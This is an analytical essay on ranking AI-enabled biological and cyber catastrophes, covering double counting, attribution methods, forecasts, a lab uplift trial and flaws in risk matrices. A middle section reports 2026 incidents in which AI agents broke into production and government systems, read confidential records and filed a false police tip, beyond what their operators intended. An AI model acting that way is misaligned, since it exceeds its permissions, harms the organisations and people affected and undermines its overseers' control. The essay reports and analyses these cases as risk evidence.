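| Attack, services working | 1% × 90% = 0.9% | 3,000 | 27 |
| Attack, services disabled | 1% × 10% = 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 |
| Total | 100% | | 32 |

If emergency services always worked, the total would be 1% × 3,000 = 30. The outage therefore adds 2 expected deaths a year, which is the 0.1% chance of both events multiplied by the 2,000 extra deaths.

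Suppose a company's biology team reports all 32 deaths and its cyber team reports the 2 that depend on the outage. Adding the two reports gives 34, because 2 deaths appear in both.

The error is larger when a disaster can't happen without both causes. If 100 expected deaths a year depend on attackers having both laboratory skills and stolen data, removing either one would prevent all 100. Teams scoring the two causes separately could each correctly count 100 deaths, and the sum would be 200.

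The 10% in the tree also needs justifying, because the two events would rarely coincide by chance. If a week-long outage has a 10% chance of happening in any year, the chance that it overlaps one particular week is only about 0.4%, which would cut the extra deaths from 2 a year to about 0.08. So the 10% implies that somebody times the outage to match the attack. An outage could overlap a long pandemic without such planning, since the same outage has a 19% chance of happening at least once in two years.

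### Three ways to assign the deaths

The simplest rule is to score only the final harm. All 32 deaths are then counted under biology, and none is counted twice. But the cyber score for this scenario is zero, so a company that assigned safety staff according to these scores would see no reason to protect emergency services, although doing so would save 2 lives a year.

Splitting the deaths between the causes gives cyber some credit, but the shares are hard to interpret. Suppose AI helps someone steal data that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 1.5%, and also raises the chance of the outage from 10% to 30%. Alone, the theft would add 16 expected deaths a year and the higher chance of an outage would add 4. Together they add 22, which is 2 more than the sum, because an outage adds more expected deaths when an attack is more likely.

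The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 22 deaths by averaging what each cause adds over the two orders in which the causes could be added. This assigns 17 deaths to the theft and 5 to the outage. The shares sum to 22, but when both causes are present, preventing either one would save more lives than its share. Stopping the theft would save 18, and returning the outage to its old probability would save 6.

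People can also disagree about which causes belong on the list. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the July break-in at Hugging Face the work of "rogue" agents. They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, rather than on the environment OpenAI designed and the decisions its managers made, risk making the company's defence for it. If an analyst adds management as a cause, the model's share of the harm falls even though the harm is unchanged. The American state laws avoid this problem because they require only that a model contributed materially. That is a reasonable test of responsibility, but it can assign the same deaths to several causes, so the results can't be added up.

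The third rule keeps all 32 deaths under biology and adds a line stating that 2 of them depend on disrupted emergency services. The table applies each rule to the original tree:

| Rule | Biology | Cyber | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final harm only | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Equal split of the 2 shared deaths | 31 | 1 | 32 |
| Separate line | 32, of which 2 depend on the outage | 0 | 32 |
| Counting under both headings | 32 | 2 | 34 |

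Reporting cyber-enabled harm on a separate line seems best because it keeps the total correct and still shows what better cyber defences could prevent. The line needs a clear label because readers may otherwise add it to the total. Its figure depends on the same uncertain probabilities as the tree. Where nobody can estimate those probabilities, as with nuclear warning systems, it is more honest to describe how a cyberattack could lead to disaster than to give a number.

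### Linked scenarios in the British register

The UK Government's 2026 register contains 87 standalone risks and 8 "linked scenarios". The guide doesn't define linked scenarios, but they are probably not combinations of disasters. They may be variants of the same risk, because 13 entries on the guide's chart share five numbers, which is eight more entries than numbers. For example, tidal, river and surface water flooding are numbered 53a, 53b and 53c.

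An older internal guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls risks "linked" if they share a cause or one causes the other, and "compound" if one makes another much worse without sharing a cause. A hacker who times an outage to help a biological attack creates linked risks, while an unrelated outage in the same week creates compound risks if it makes the attack much worse. Officials recorded such connections in each risk's summary but scored only single events.

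That approach leaves out some of the harm, since two disasters together can do more damage than the sum of each alone. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review of the government's 2019 method, recommended a study across government to map how risks depend on each other, but warned that quantifying these links is very challenging. Officials still seem to rely mainly on description. In March 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that policy makers are "encouraged to identify both linked risks and compounding risks" at every update (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2026).

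British planners instead prepare for consequences that many disasters share, which the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) calls a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning. For example, a stock of bottled water is useful whether an accident or a hacker cuts off the water supply. The older method also discouraged officials from including several scenarios with very similar consequences, which would reduce duplication.

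Some entries in the register still overlap. A cyberattack on water infrastructure has its own entry, and such an attack could also cause the water failure covered by another. This causes no error in the register because officials don't add the entries together. But an AI developer who converted the entries into expected deaths and added them up could count some of the same victims twice.

The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* treats cyber operations as part of a larger scenario, in which an enemy country uses them together with missiles against infrastructure. Scoring that scenario as a whole avoids double counting, but the score doesn't show how much damage the cyber operations add.

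### AI agents in real systems

Official warnings in 2026 mostly concern whether attackers can disrupt infrastructure, rather than the other disasters that might follow. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that critical infrastructure, including energy, faces escalating cyber challenges. TechRound reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told operators to prepare for attacks after hackers struck a Polish heat and power plant and several renewable generators just after Christmas. The UK Government says AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. These warnings help in judging how likely an outage is, but they give no probability that an outage would make an epidemic or a war worse.

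The agent incidents are more direct evidence of what AI systems can do without instructions. The table separates the access agents gained from the harm that followed. It draws on Hindustan Times, iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*, The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) and Cross's *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (2026).

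| Incident | Access gained | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Production systems | Systems compromised for about two and a half days |
| Australian government | Four websites, one with Medicare statistics | Files written; no evidence that agents touched individuals' medical or criminal records |
| Indian organisations | Live business systems | Personal and confidential records read; damage "relatively limited" |
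| US government | Some website data | No damage specified |
| Philadelphia police | No break-in reported | False murder tip |
| OpenAI agent's email scripts | None | None, because the agent never ran them |

Based on these reports, no incident comes close to either threshold in the American state laws. The Philadelphia tip is the closest to the emergency-response route, but one false report is far from disabling a city's emergency services.

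Models from more than one developer were involved. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists break-ins by Claude models at three organisations between April and July and by a Gemini model at three companies in May. The agents in India also came from several providers.

Some reports of AI hacking make access sound like harm. Ghoshal (2026), in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, reported that an OpenAI model had accessed sensitive Australian health and crime data, but OpenAI found no evidence that its agents touched individuals' records. The company was investigating its own agents, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, reported that the agents targeted US sites run by the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department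 of Education. But Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Tried to Hack US and Canadian Government Sites*, describes failed attempts, which are evidence of what agents will try but not of what they can access.

The closest case to the data-theft route is disputed. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* reports allegations that an AI agent used by a Pentagon contractor sent login details and a map of an internal network to an outside website. The contractor's employer, Accenture, said an independent investigation had found them without merit. Even if the allegations are true, they don't involve weapons research or model weights.

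In an event tree, the incidents raise the estimated probability of the first step, unauthorised access, but are little evidence of how often access leads to disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst had put the yearly chance of a serious break-in by an AI agent at 10% and now treats it as certain. If one such break-in in 100,000 leads to a disaster that kills 1,000 people, the expected toll rises from 0.001 deaths a year to 0.01. If one in 100 does, the toll rises from 1 to 10. The incidents justify the tenfold increase in both cases, but they can't show which case is closer to the truth.

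The public record is too incomplete for the lack of reported deaths to show that the second step is rare. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents of agents taking harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. None of the affected Indian organisations noticed the access themselves. They learned of it because the AI developers reviewed their own agents' activity and told the government.

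An Indian official credited those reviews with limiting the damage, but criminals will not report their own break-ins. India's cybersecurity agency also described a separate campaign in which attackers deliberately used AI tools and shortened the usual gap of several days between getting in and doing damage. Defenders use that time to stop the attack, so a shorter gap makes damage more likely.

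## Does severity justify the priority given to biological risk?

Severity justifies strict safeguards against biological misuse, but it doesn't show that biology should take priority over cyber. A man-made epidemic could kill millions, and no known cyberattack has come close to that. But the right priority also depends on how much AI raises the chance of such an epidemic, and the evidence on that is weak. In the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI models did no better on the main outcome than beginners with only the internet. OpenAI has also released a model that it places at its highest danger level for cyberattacks, so biology no longer has the clear lead over cyber that it had in 2025.

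### How far the priority still holds

Biological and cyber risks formally have similar standing. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has a framework that covers at least two of three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or improve themselves. The Forum says these frameworks suit risks that meet four conditions: AI adds to the danger, the harm could be very large, there is a credible route to it, and it would be sudden or hard to reverse. An unlikely disaster can qualify if it would be severe enough.

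The priority is easier to see in what companies did. Anterola and colleagues record the decisions on several models:

| Model | Biological and chemical threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Lower level treated as crossed | None |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Treated as High | Below High |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Lower level still treated as crossed, upper level not | None |
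| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Treated as High | High |

The first two biological decisions were precautions. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, but applied the stricter rules. Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters against weapons-related requests and tighter security for the model's weights. OpenAI did not treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026.

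Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues point to the result two months later. When GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's High level, OpenAI added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network attack, but Anthropic's policy did not require any precautions, though the company could still take them.

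In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical cyber level. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

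Astra went from High to Critical territory about seven months after OpenAI's first High model. This is strong evidence that cyber ability is growing fast, but not that a cyberattack would be worse than an epidemic, because OpenAI's Critical cyber level isn't tied to any number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

### The case for putting biology first

The main argument for giving priority to biological risk is the size of its worst case. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, 2.5 million deaths are equivalent to $35.5 trillion, which is 237 times the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti suggest as a rough upper limit for the damage from a computer worm. The worm would have to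 be 237 times as likely as the epidemic to match its expected harm. Even at $1 million a life, it would have to be about 17 times as likely.

The gap is much smaller for the worst attack on payment systems in the Lloyd's scenarios, which would cost $16 trillion, though Lloyd's has few precedents to base that estimate on.

Biological harm is also harder to reverse than damage to computers, and vaccines take longer to arrive than software patches. Knowledge of how to cause an epidemic stays dangerous until people have some defence against it. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, took almost a year to go from a published genetic sequence to approval.

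Slow defences make it dangerous to learn from mistakes. If a developer's cyber safeguards are too weak, a rise in fraud or a few break-ins may reveal the error in time to correct it, but the first clear sign that its biological safeguards are too weak could be an epidemic.

### The case against

Cyber harm is already happening, while nobody has confirmed an epidemic caused with help from AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that the greatest current pressure comes from crime and misuse, false information and failures of critical systems. It also cites an OECD monitor that recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Those records come from media reports and include deepfakes and disputed automated decisions, so they are a poor measure of how fast cyberattacks are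 growing. Victim surveys and hospital records are better evidence of cyber harm.

If AI doesn't help anyone start an epidemic, safeguards on AI models won't prevent any deaths, however many people an epidemic would kill. Supporters of prioritizing biological risk therefore need evidence that AI provides such help, as well as evidence of severity.

### What happened when beginners used AI in a laboratory

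*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct public test of uplift so far. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

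The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

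Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a bit more than a doubling.

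AI seems to help beginners more with computer-based biology problems than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on computer-based problems for up to 13 hours, and those with AI did substantially better than those without. The laboratory participants had to work with their hands and judge by eye whether something had gone wrong. Those with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Beginners may also fail to notice when a model gives them a wrong answer.

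The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate, simplified tasks. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models were from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence about models released since.

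### Forecasts of AI-related epidemics

Righetti estimates the harm if AI reached a much higher level of capability, where it enabled an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make an influenza virus and also gave useful help with planning. The estimate covers only individuals and very small groups. It combines the number of people with the ability, the share who would try, the chance that somebody stops them, the chance that an outbreak spreads and the likely death toll. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and gave their own figures.

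*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked a larger panel, of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be if AI had a set of abilities that included matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

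| Median estimate | Yearly chance without the AI abilities | Yearly chance with them | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 rising to 14,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 rising to 8,000 |
| Experts on the larger panel | 0.3% | 1.5% | Not given |

All three estimates rise five- to sevenfold, but they are less reliable than this agreement suggests. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the panels had no past attacks of this kind to learn from.

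The abilities in these forecasts also differ from what the trial measured. The trial's success rates give a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI of 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so mid-2025 models probably fell short of Righetti's ten-point threshold, even on simplified tasks. But Anterola and colleagues report that models have since scored about 52% on one virology test where the expert baseline is about 22%, so the larger panel's test condition may be close to being met or already met. Which condition matters more depends on how much a model's test answers help people do laboratory work, and the trial suggests that they help beginners little.

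Most forecasters took the trial as mildly good news and slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This is a weaker link between uplift and outbreaks than in Righetti's model, perhaps because the forecasters' question covered every human cause, including some that coaching beginners would barely affect.

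### Comparing the two in dollars

Righetti's estimate implies 12,000 extra deaths a year. At $14.2 million a life, that is equivalent to about $170 billion, or about $85 billion using the reviewers' figure of 6,000 extra deaths. (Righetti gives roughly $100 billion, which implies a lower value for each life.) Anterola and colleagues put the extra cybercrime at $67.9 billion. Both calculations assume that the public can use a capable model without strong new safeguards.

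The cyber figure depends on models that already exist, while the biological one depends on an ability that AI may not have yet. If there is a 40% chance that AI has that ability, Righetti's $170 billion falls to $68 billion, which equals the cyber figure. With the reviewers' figures, the chance would have to be 80% for the two to be equal.

Those figures use medians, but expected harm should use the mean. Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000, and the high end pulls the mean far above the median of 14,000. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, the mean is about 58,000 deaths with AI and 8,000 without. The extra 50,000 deaths are equivalent to about $710 billion, which lowers the break-even chance from 40% to about 10%.

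The cyber figure also varies widely, from $18 billion to $164 billion under other reasonable assumptions about criminals and defenders, and it excludes deaths. The biological figure excludes governments, larger groups and diseases that don't spread. So neither domain clearly has the higher expected harm, even though severity is far higher for biology.

### Two surveys that can't settle the ranking

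The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) avoided some of these conversions by using one definition of catastrophe for every danger. The threshold was about 800 million deaths, or a tenth of humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the tournament's 89 superforecasters and 80 experts both thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

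That result counts somewhat against putting biology first. But the tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, and its forecasts covered biological risk from all sources rather than the risk AI adds. An epidemic can also be a historic disaster without coming near the threshold, as COVID-19 was when it killed about 22 million people.

MIT's 2026 survey has a much lower threshold and is more recent, but it puts biological weapons and cyberattacks in the same category. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks. The five-year period began in late 2025. At the top two levels, the definitions include these amounts:

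| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |

The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from weapons and cyberattacks together at 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1–27.5%). With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to 12%.

Much of the 21% may come from cyber losses, so it doesn't necessarily support the biological priority. A major cyberattack could pass the survey's $100 billion threshold without killing anybody. The larger forecasting panel put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 1.5%, even with advanced AI. That is about 7% over five years, for an event a tenth as deadly as the survey's death threshold. The two groups of experts may disagree, but if they don't, epidemics account for less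 than half of the 21%.

The average scores are even less helpful. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49 out of 5 and false information scored 3.44, yet the chance of catastrophe from false information was 12.8%, compared with 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Averaging the levels hid most of the difference in the chance of catastrophe, which is what matters for this argument. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the different kinds of catastrophe in their definition may not be equally bad.

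### Why chemical and nuclear weapons rank lower

Chemical weapons rank below biological ones mainly because poison doesn't spread from victim to victim, which limits how many people an attack can kill. AI might help someone about as much with chemistry as with biology, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds cover both. But the same increase in the chance of an attack adds fewer expected deaths when the attack is chemical.

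Nuclear weapons have no such limit on severity, but OpenAI lists them only as a research subject. They rank lower as an AI risk because advice can't replace the scarce, closely guarded material a bomb requires.

| Danger | Limit on severity | Limit on what AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious disease | Weak, because harm spreads | Uncertain, because hands-on skill still matters |
| Chemical attack | Strong | Moderate, because attackers still need materials and skill |
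| Radiological attack | Strong for deaths, weaker for clean-up costs | Strong, because attackers need radioactive material |
| Nuclear attack | Weak, especially if it starts a war | Strong, because attackers need guarded material |
| Cyberattack | Moderate, because people can repair much of the damage | Weak, because AI can do much of the work itself |

These judgements are rough, but they explain how the tournament's forecasters could rank nuclear weapons above biology while AI developers do the reverse. Several governments already have nuclear weapons and could start a nuclear war without AI, so a developer that restricts its model would probably do little to reduce that danger. The table omits indirect routes, such as false signals in a nuclear warning system, where AI might add more risk.

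### What the answer depends on

Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give rare, extreme outcomes. Someone who plans for a typical bad year will focus on cyber, because cyber losses occur every year and a man-made epidemic almost certainly won't happen in a given year, while someone who mainly wants to avoid millions of deaths will focus on biology even at low odds. Using the mean instead of the median lowers the break-even chance from 40% to 10%, so two people could accept all of Righetti's numbers and still rank the dangers differently.

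The probability of uplift is easier to investigate. A larger trial with current models, or with people who already have some laboratory training, could show whether AI is now closer to Righetti's ten-point bar. A result near zero would considerably weaken the case for prioritizing biological risk, and a large effect would strengthen it, though the forecasters' answers suggest that risk would rise more slowly than skill.

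Tractability, meaning how much harm the available safeguards can prevent, could reverse a ranking based on expected harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI has the dangerous biological ability, making the expected loss $34 billion a year. Safeguards that prevented half of it would save $17 billion, while cyber safeguards that prevented only 10% of $67.9 billion in cyber losses would save less than $7 billion. The percentages in this example are invented, but cyber safeguards do face a particular difficulty because attackers and defenders often ask for the same help. OpenAI expects Astra's protections to interrupt some legitimate security work. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, leaving about one in 12 for other protections to catch.

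People also disagree about what to do when the evidence is poor. Some think companies should put most effort where they can measure harm, since otherwise they could spend a large share of their budget on any sufficiently frightening story. Others think waiting for better evidence is also risky, because that evidence might come from an epidemic. The second view seems right for biology, because a few extra refusals do little harm compared with a small chance of millions of deaths. But it doesn't justify leaving cyber without a threshold. Anthropic acted on biology when it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and by April 2026 the evidence of dangerous ability was stronger for cyber.

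## What is lost when pandemics and infrastructure failures share one ranking?

A pandemic and a power failure can have the same rank even if they differ in how many people they kill, how certain that number is, who suffers, how long the harm lasts and what would prevent it. Grids that rank risks by likelihood and severity also sometimes put a smaller risk above a larger one. Some philosophers doubt that deaths and lost services have a common unit. Governments still have to divide their budgets between pandemics and power failures, so it is better to report each kind of harm separately and, when a choice requires comparing them, to state openly how much of one counts as equal to a given amount of the other.

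### Differences that one grade leaves out

Britain's top grade for deaths covers every event that kills more than 1,000 people. Suppose vaccines could reduce an epidemic's toll from 500,000 to 5,000, and spare transformers could reduce a blackout's toll from 1,100 to 900. The vaccines would save 495,000 lives but leave the epidemic in the top grade. The transformers would save only 200 but move the blackout down a grade, so an official trying to improve the grades would buy the transformers.

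Two events can have the same central estimate but very different uncertainty. If experts expect a blackout to kill 4,000 to 6,000 people, planners can work out how many generators to buy. If the range for a new disease is 50 to 500,000 deaths, research that narrows it may be worth more than any stockpile. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) suggests a safety buffer that keeps borderline AI risks out of a lower tier, with a wider margin where measurement is poor. That is sensible, but a reader who sees only the final tier can't tell whether a risk is there because the expected harm is large or because it is poorly understood.

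A total also doesn't show who is harmed. In a week without power, most households throw away some food, but a person on a home ventilator may die. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes that severity scores for AI incidents take vulnerability into account. One of its examples is a chatbot that reinforces delusions in a user who already has psychosis. This makes sense for injuries and distress, where the same event does more harm to some people, but applying it to deaths would mean counting some lives for more than others.

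Gomez and colleagues also treat irreversibility as a separate test. They ask whether people can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems and return society to its earlier state. After a week-long outage, engineers may manage the first three, but some bankrupt firms will never reopen.

How long a failure lasts matters even when the total number of person-days is the same. If 100 million people lose power for a day, or one million lose it for 100 days, the total is 100 million person-days. Most people can wait out a day, but many would have to move if the power stayed off for 100. The European Union's rules on computer failures at financial firms have separate thresholds for incidents longer than 24 hours, clients affected and money lost.

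A ranking considers each risk separately, so it can hide the value of a response that helps with several. Suppose a vaccine programme would save 5 lives a year in epidemics, while extra hospital beds at the same cost would save 7, 3 in epidemics and 4 in outages. If epidemics ranked first, an official who funded the best response to the top-ranked risk would choose the vaccines, even though the beds would save more lives.

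### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that these ratings can put risks in the wrong order.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably get the top rating for frequency, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. In the same way, a severity scale could rank frequent small online frauds below rare, spectacular cyberattacks even when the frauds do more total harm.

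A matrix can even do worse than chance when more severe risks are less frequent. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out Cox's argument for this. Suppose severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. If each scale is divided at 0.5, a risk that is low on both scales is rated low, and a risk that is high on one is rated medium. But severity multiplied by frequency is smaller for every medium risk than for any low one, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order.

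| Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

The product of severity and frequency is largest when both are 0.375, and it falls toward either end of the range. The low-rated risks are all in the middle, with products of 0.125 or more, and the medium-rated risks are all at the ends, with products of 0.125 or less. So the matrix is wrong every time it ranks a medium risk above a low one, whereas a coin flip would be right half the time. Pandemics and cyberattacks roughly fit this pattern, because the worst ones are rare and the common ones are mild.

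Better cells can't fully solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains three conditions that Cox thought a matrix should meet:

- Every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- A small increase in likelihood and severity never moves a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
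- Risks of equal size get the same rating, at least in the top and bottom categories.

Only one three-colour design for a three-by-three grid meets all of them. The row for the lowest likelihood and the column for the lowest severity are green, the cell where both are highest is red, and the rest are yellow. A very unlikely pandemic is therefore rated green however many people it would kill, because its row includes likelihoods close to zero.

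These are errors only if likelihood times severity is the right measure of risk. Someone who thinks a single catastrophe is worse than many small losses with the same total might reasonably rank the 10-pound leak first.

The problem may also be less common in practice than in theory. Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as in Cox's argument, but the matrix still correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones. It misranked risks only when the researchers added invented cases that fitted the same pattern. However, the largest risk in the "low" category was about 1,000 times the smallest. Krisper would replace matrices with numerical estimates, while Vatanpour and colleagues would use them to inform decisions but not to determine them. For biological attacks, where the numerical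 estimates are mostly guesses, the second view seems more realistic.

Another fix is to calculate the ratings from explicit probabilities. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) does this for public hazard warnings and includes a consistent method for checking them afterward. The method should work well for storms, but a pandemic forecaster might wait decades for enough cases to check.

### Do deaths and lost services have a common unit?

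Even a perfect matrix needs a way to put deaths and lost services on the same severity axis. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two things incommensurable if they "lack a common measure". In a weak sense, people can rank them but can't say how much better one is. In a stronger sense, neither is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either.

*Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But they don't seem exactly equal either, because then a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

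The same test works for disasters. Suppose a minister thinks an epidemic with 5,000 deaths and a $100 billion outage are about equally bad. If they were exactly equal, a $101 billion outage would be worse than the epidemic. If the minister still can't say whether the epidemic or the $101 billion outage is worse, then the minister didn't think the original two were exactly equal.

Raz also argued that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Many people would be insulted by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. He thought that someone who regards companionship and money as exchangeable is unable to have that kind of relationship, and didn't conclude that companionship is worth more. Some people might similarly feel that a government that puts a price on its citizens' deaths has the wrong relationship with them. Chang objects that, on Raz's account, whether two things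 are incommensurable depends on which social conventions a person takes part in. That is a particular problem here because governments already put a price on small risks of death.

Chang thinks hard cases can still be comparable. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one clearly less creative than Mozart. Since a small step shouldn't make comparison impossible, she concludes that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable too, though neither is more creative and they are not equal. She calls them "on a par". An epidemic with one death is clearly less bad than the $100 billion outage, and one with five million deaths is clearly worse. If Chang is right, the epidemics in between are comparable with the outage too, even where neither is worse.

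Other philosophers think these cases show only vagueness or ignorance. "Worse" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does, or one disaster may be worse even though no one knows which.

The economist Amartya Sen held that a choice is justified if no alternative is better. This lets a government act without a common unit, but a series of justified choices could leave it worse off. Suppose it replaces a programme that would save 5,000 lives with one that would prevent the $100 billion outage, then replaces that with one that would save 4,900 lives. If neither programme in each swap is better than the other, both swaps are justified, yet 100 more people die than under the original programme. Sticking to an earlier choice would avoid this, but a new government may not feel bound by it.

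### Can many small losses outweigh a death?

When we add up an outage's losses, we assume that enough small losses can outweigh a death. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that they can't. In his view, a health service should forgo saving one young adult's life if it could instead prevent enough cases of paraplegia, but not if it could only prevent mild headaches, however many. T. M. Scanlon defended a similar view in 1998.

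Voorhoeve weighs a person's claim against a stranger's life only if that person could reasonably put their own loss ahead of the stranger's life. Someone facing paralysis meets this test, but someone facing a headache doesn't, even if a billion others have headaches too. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 64% agreed with both judgments, though Voorhoeve says the sample is unrepresentative.

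A $100 billion outage that affects 100 million people costs them an average of $1,000 each. Few people could put $1,000 ahead of a stranger's life, so on this view most of the loss might not count against even one death. But some people would lose much more than the average, such as a business or a supply of refrigerated medicine, and their claims might count. An analyst would therefore need to know how the losses are distributed as well as the total.

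One objection is that this view can make the order of two options depend on a third. Suppose a billion lost fingers outweigh 1,000 cases of paraplegia, and 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, but a lost finger is too small a harm to count against a death. A health service that can prevent either the lost fingers or the paraplegia should save the fingers. If saving the dying person were a third option, it should prevent the paraplegia instead, so adding an option it won't choose changes what it should do. In a common ranking, adding a pandemic could likewise reverse the order of two cyberattacks.

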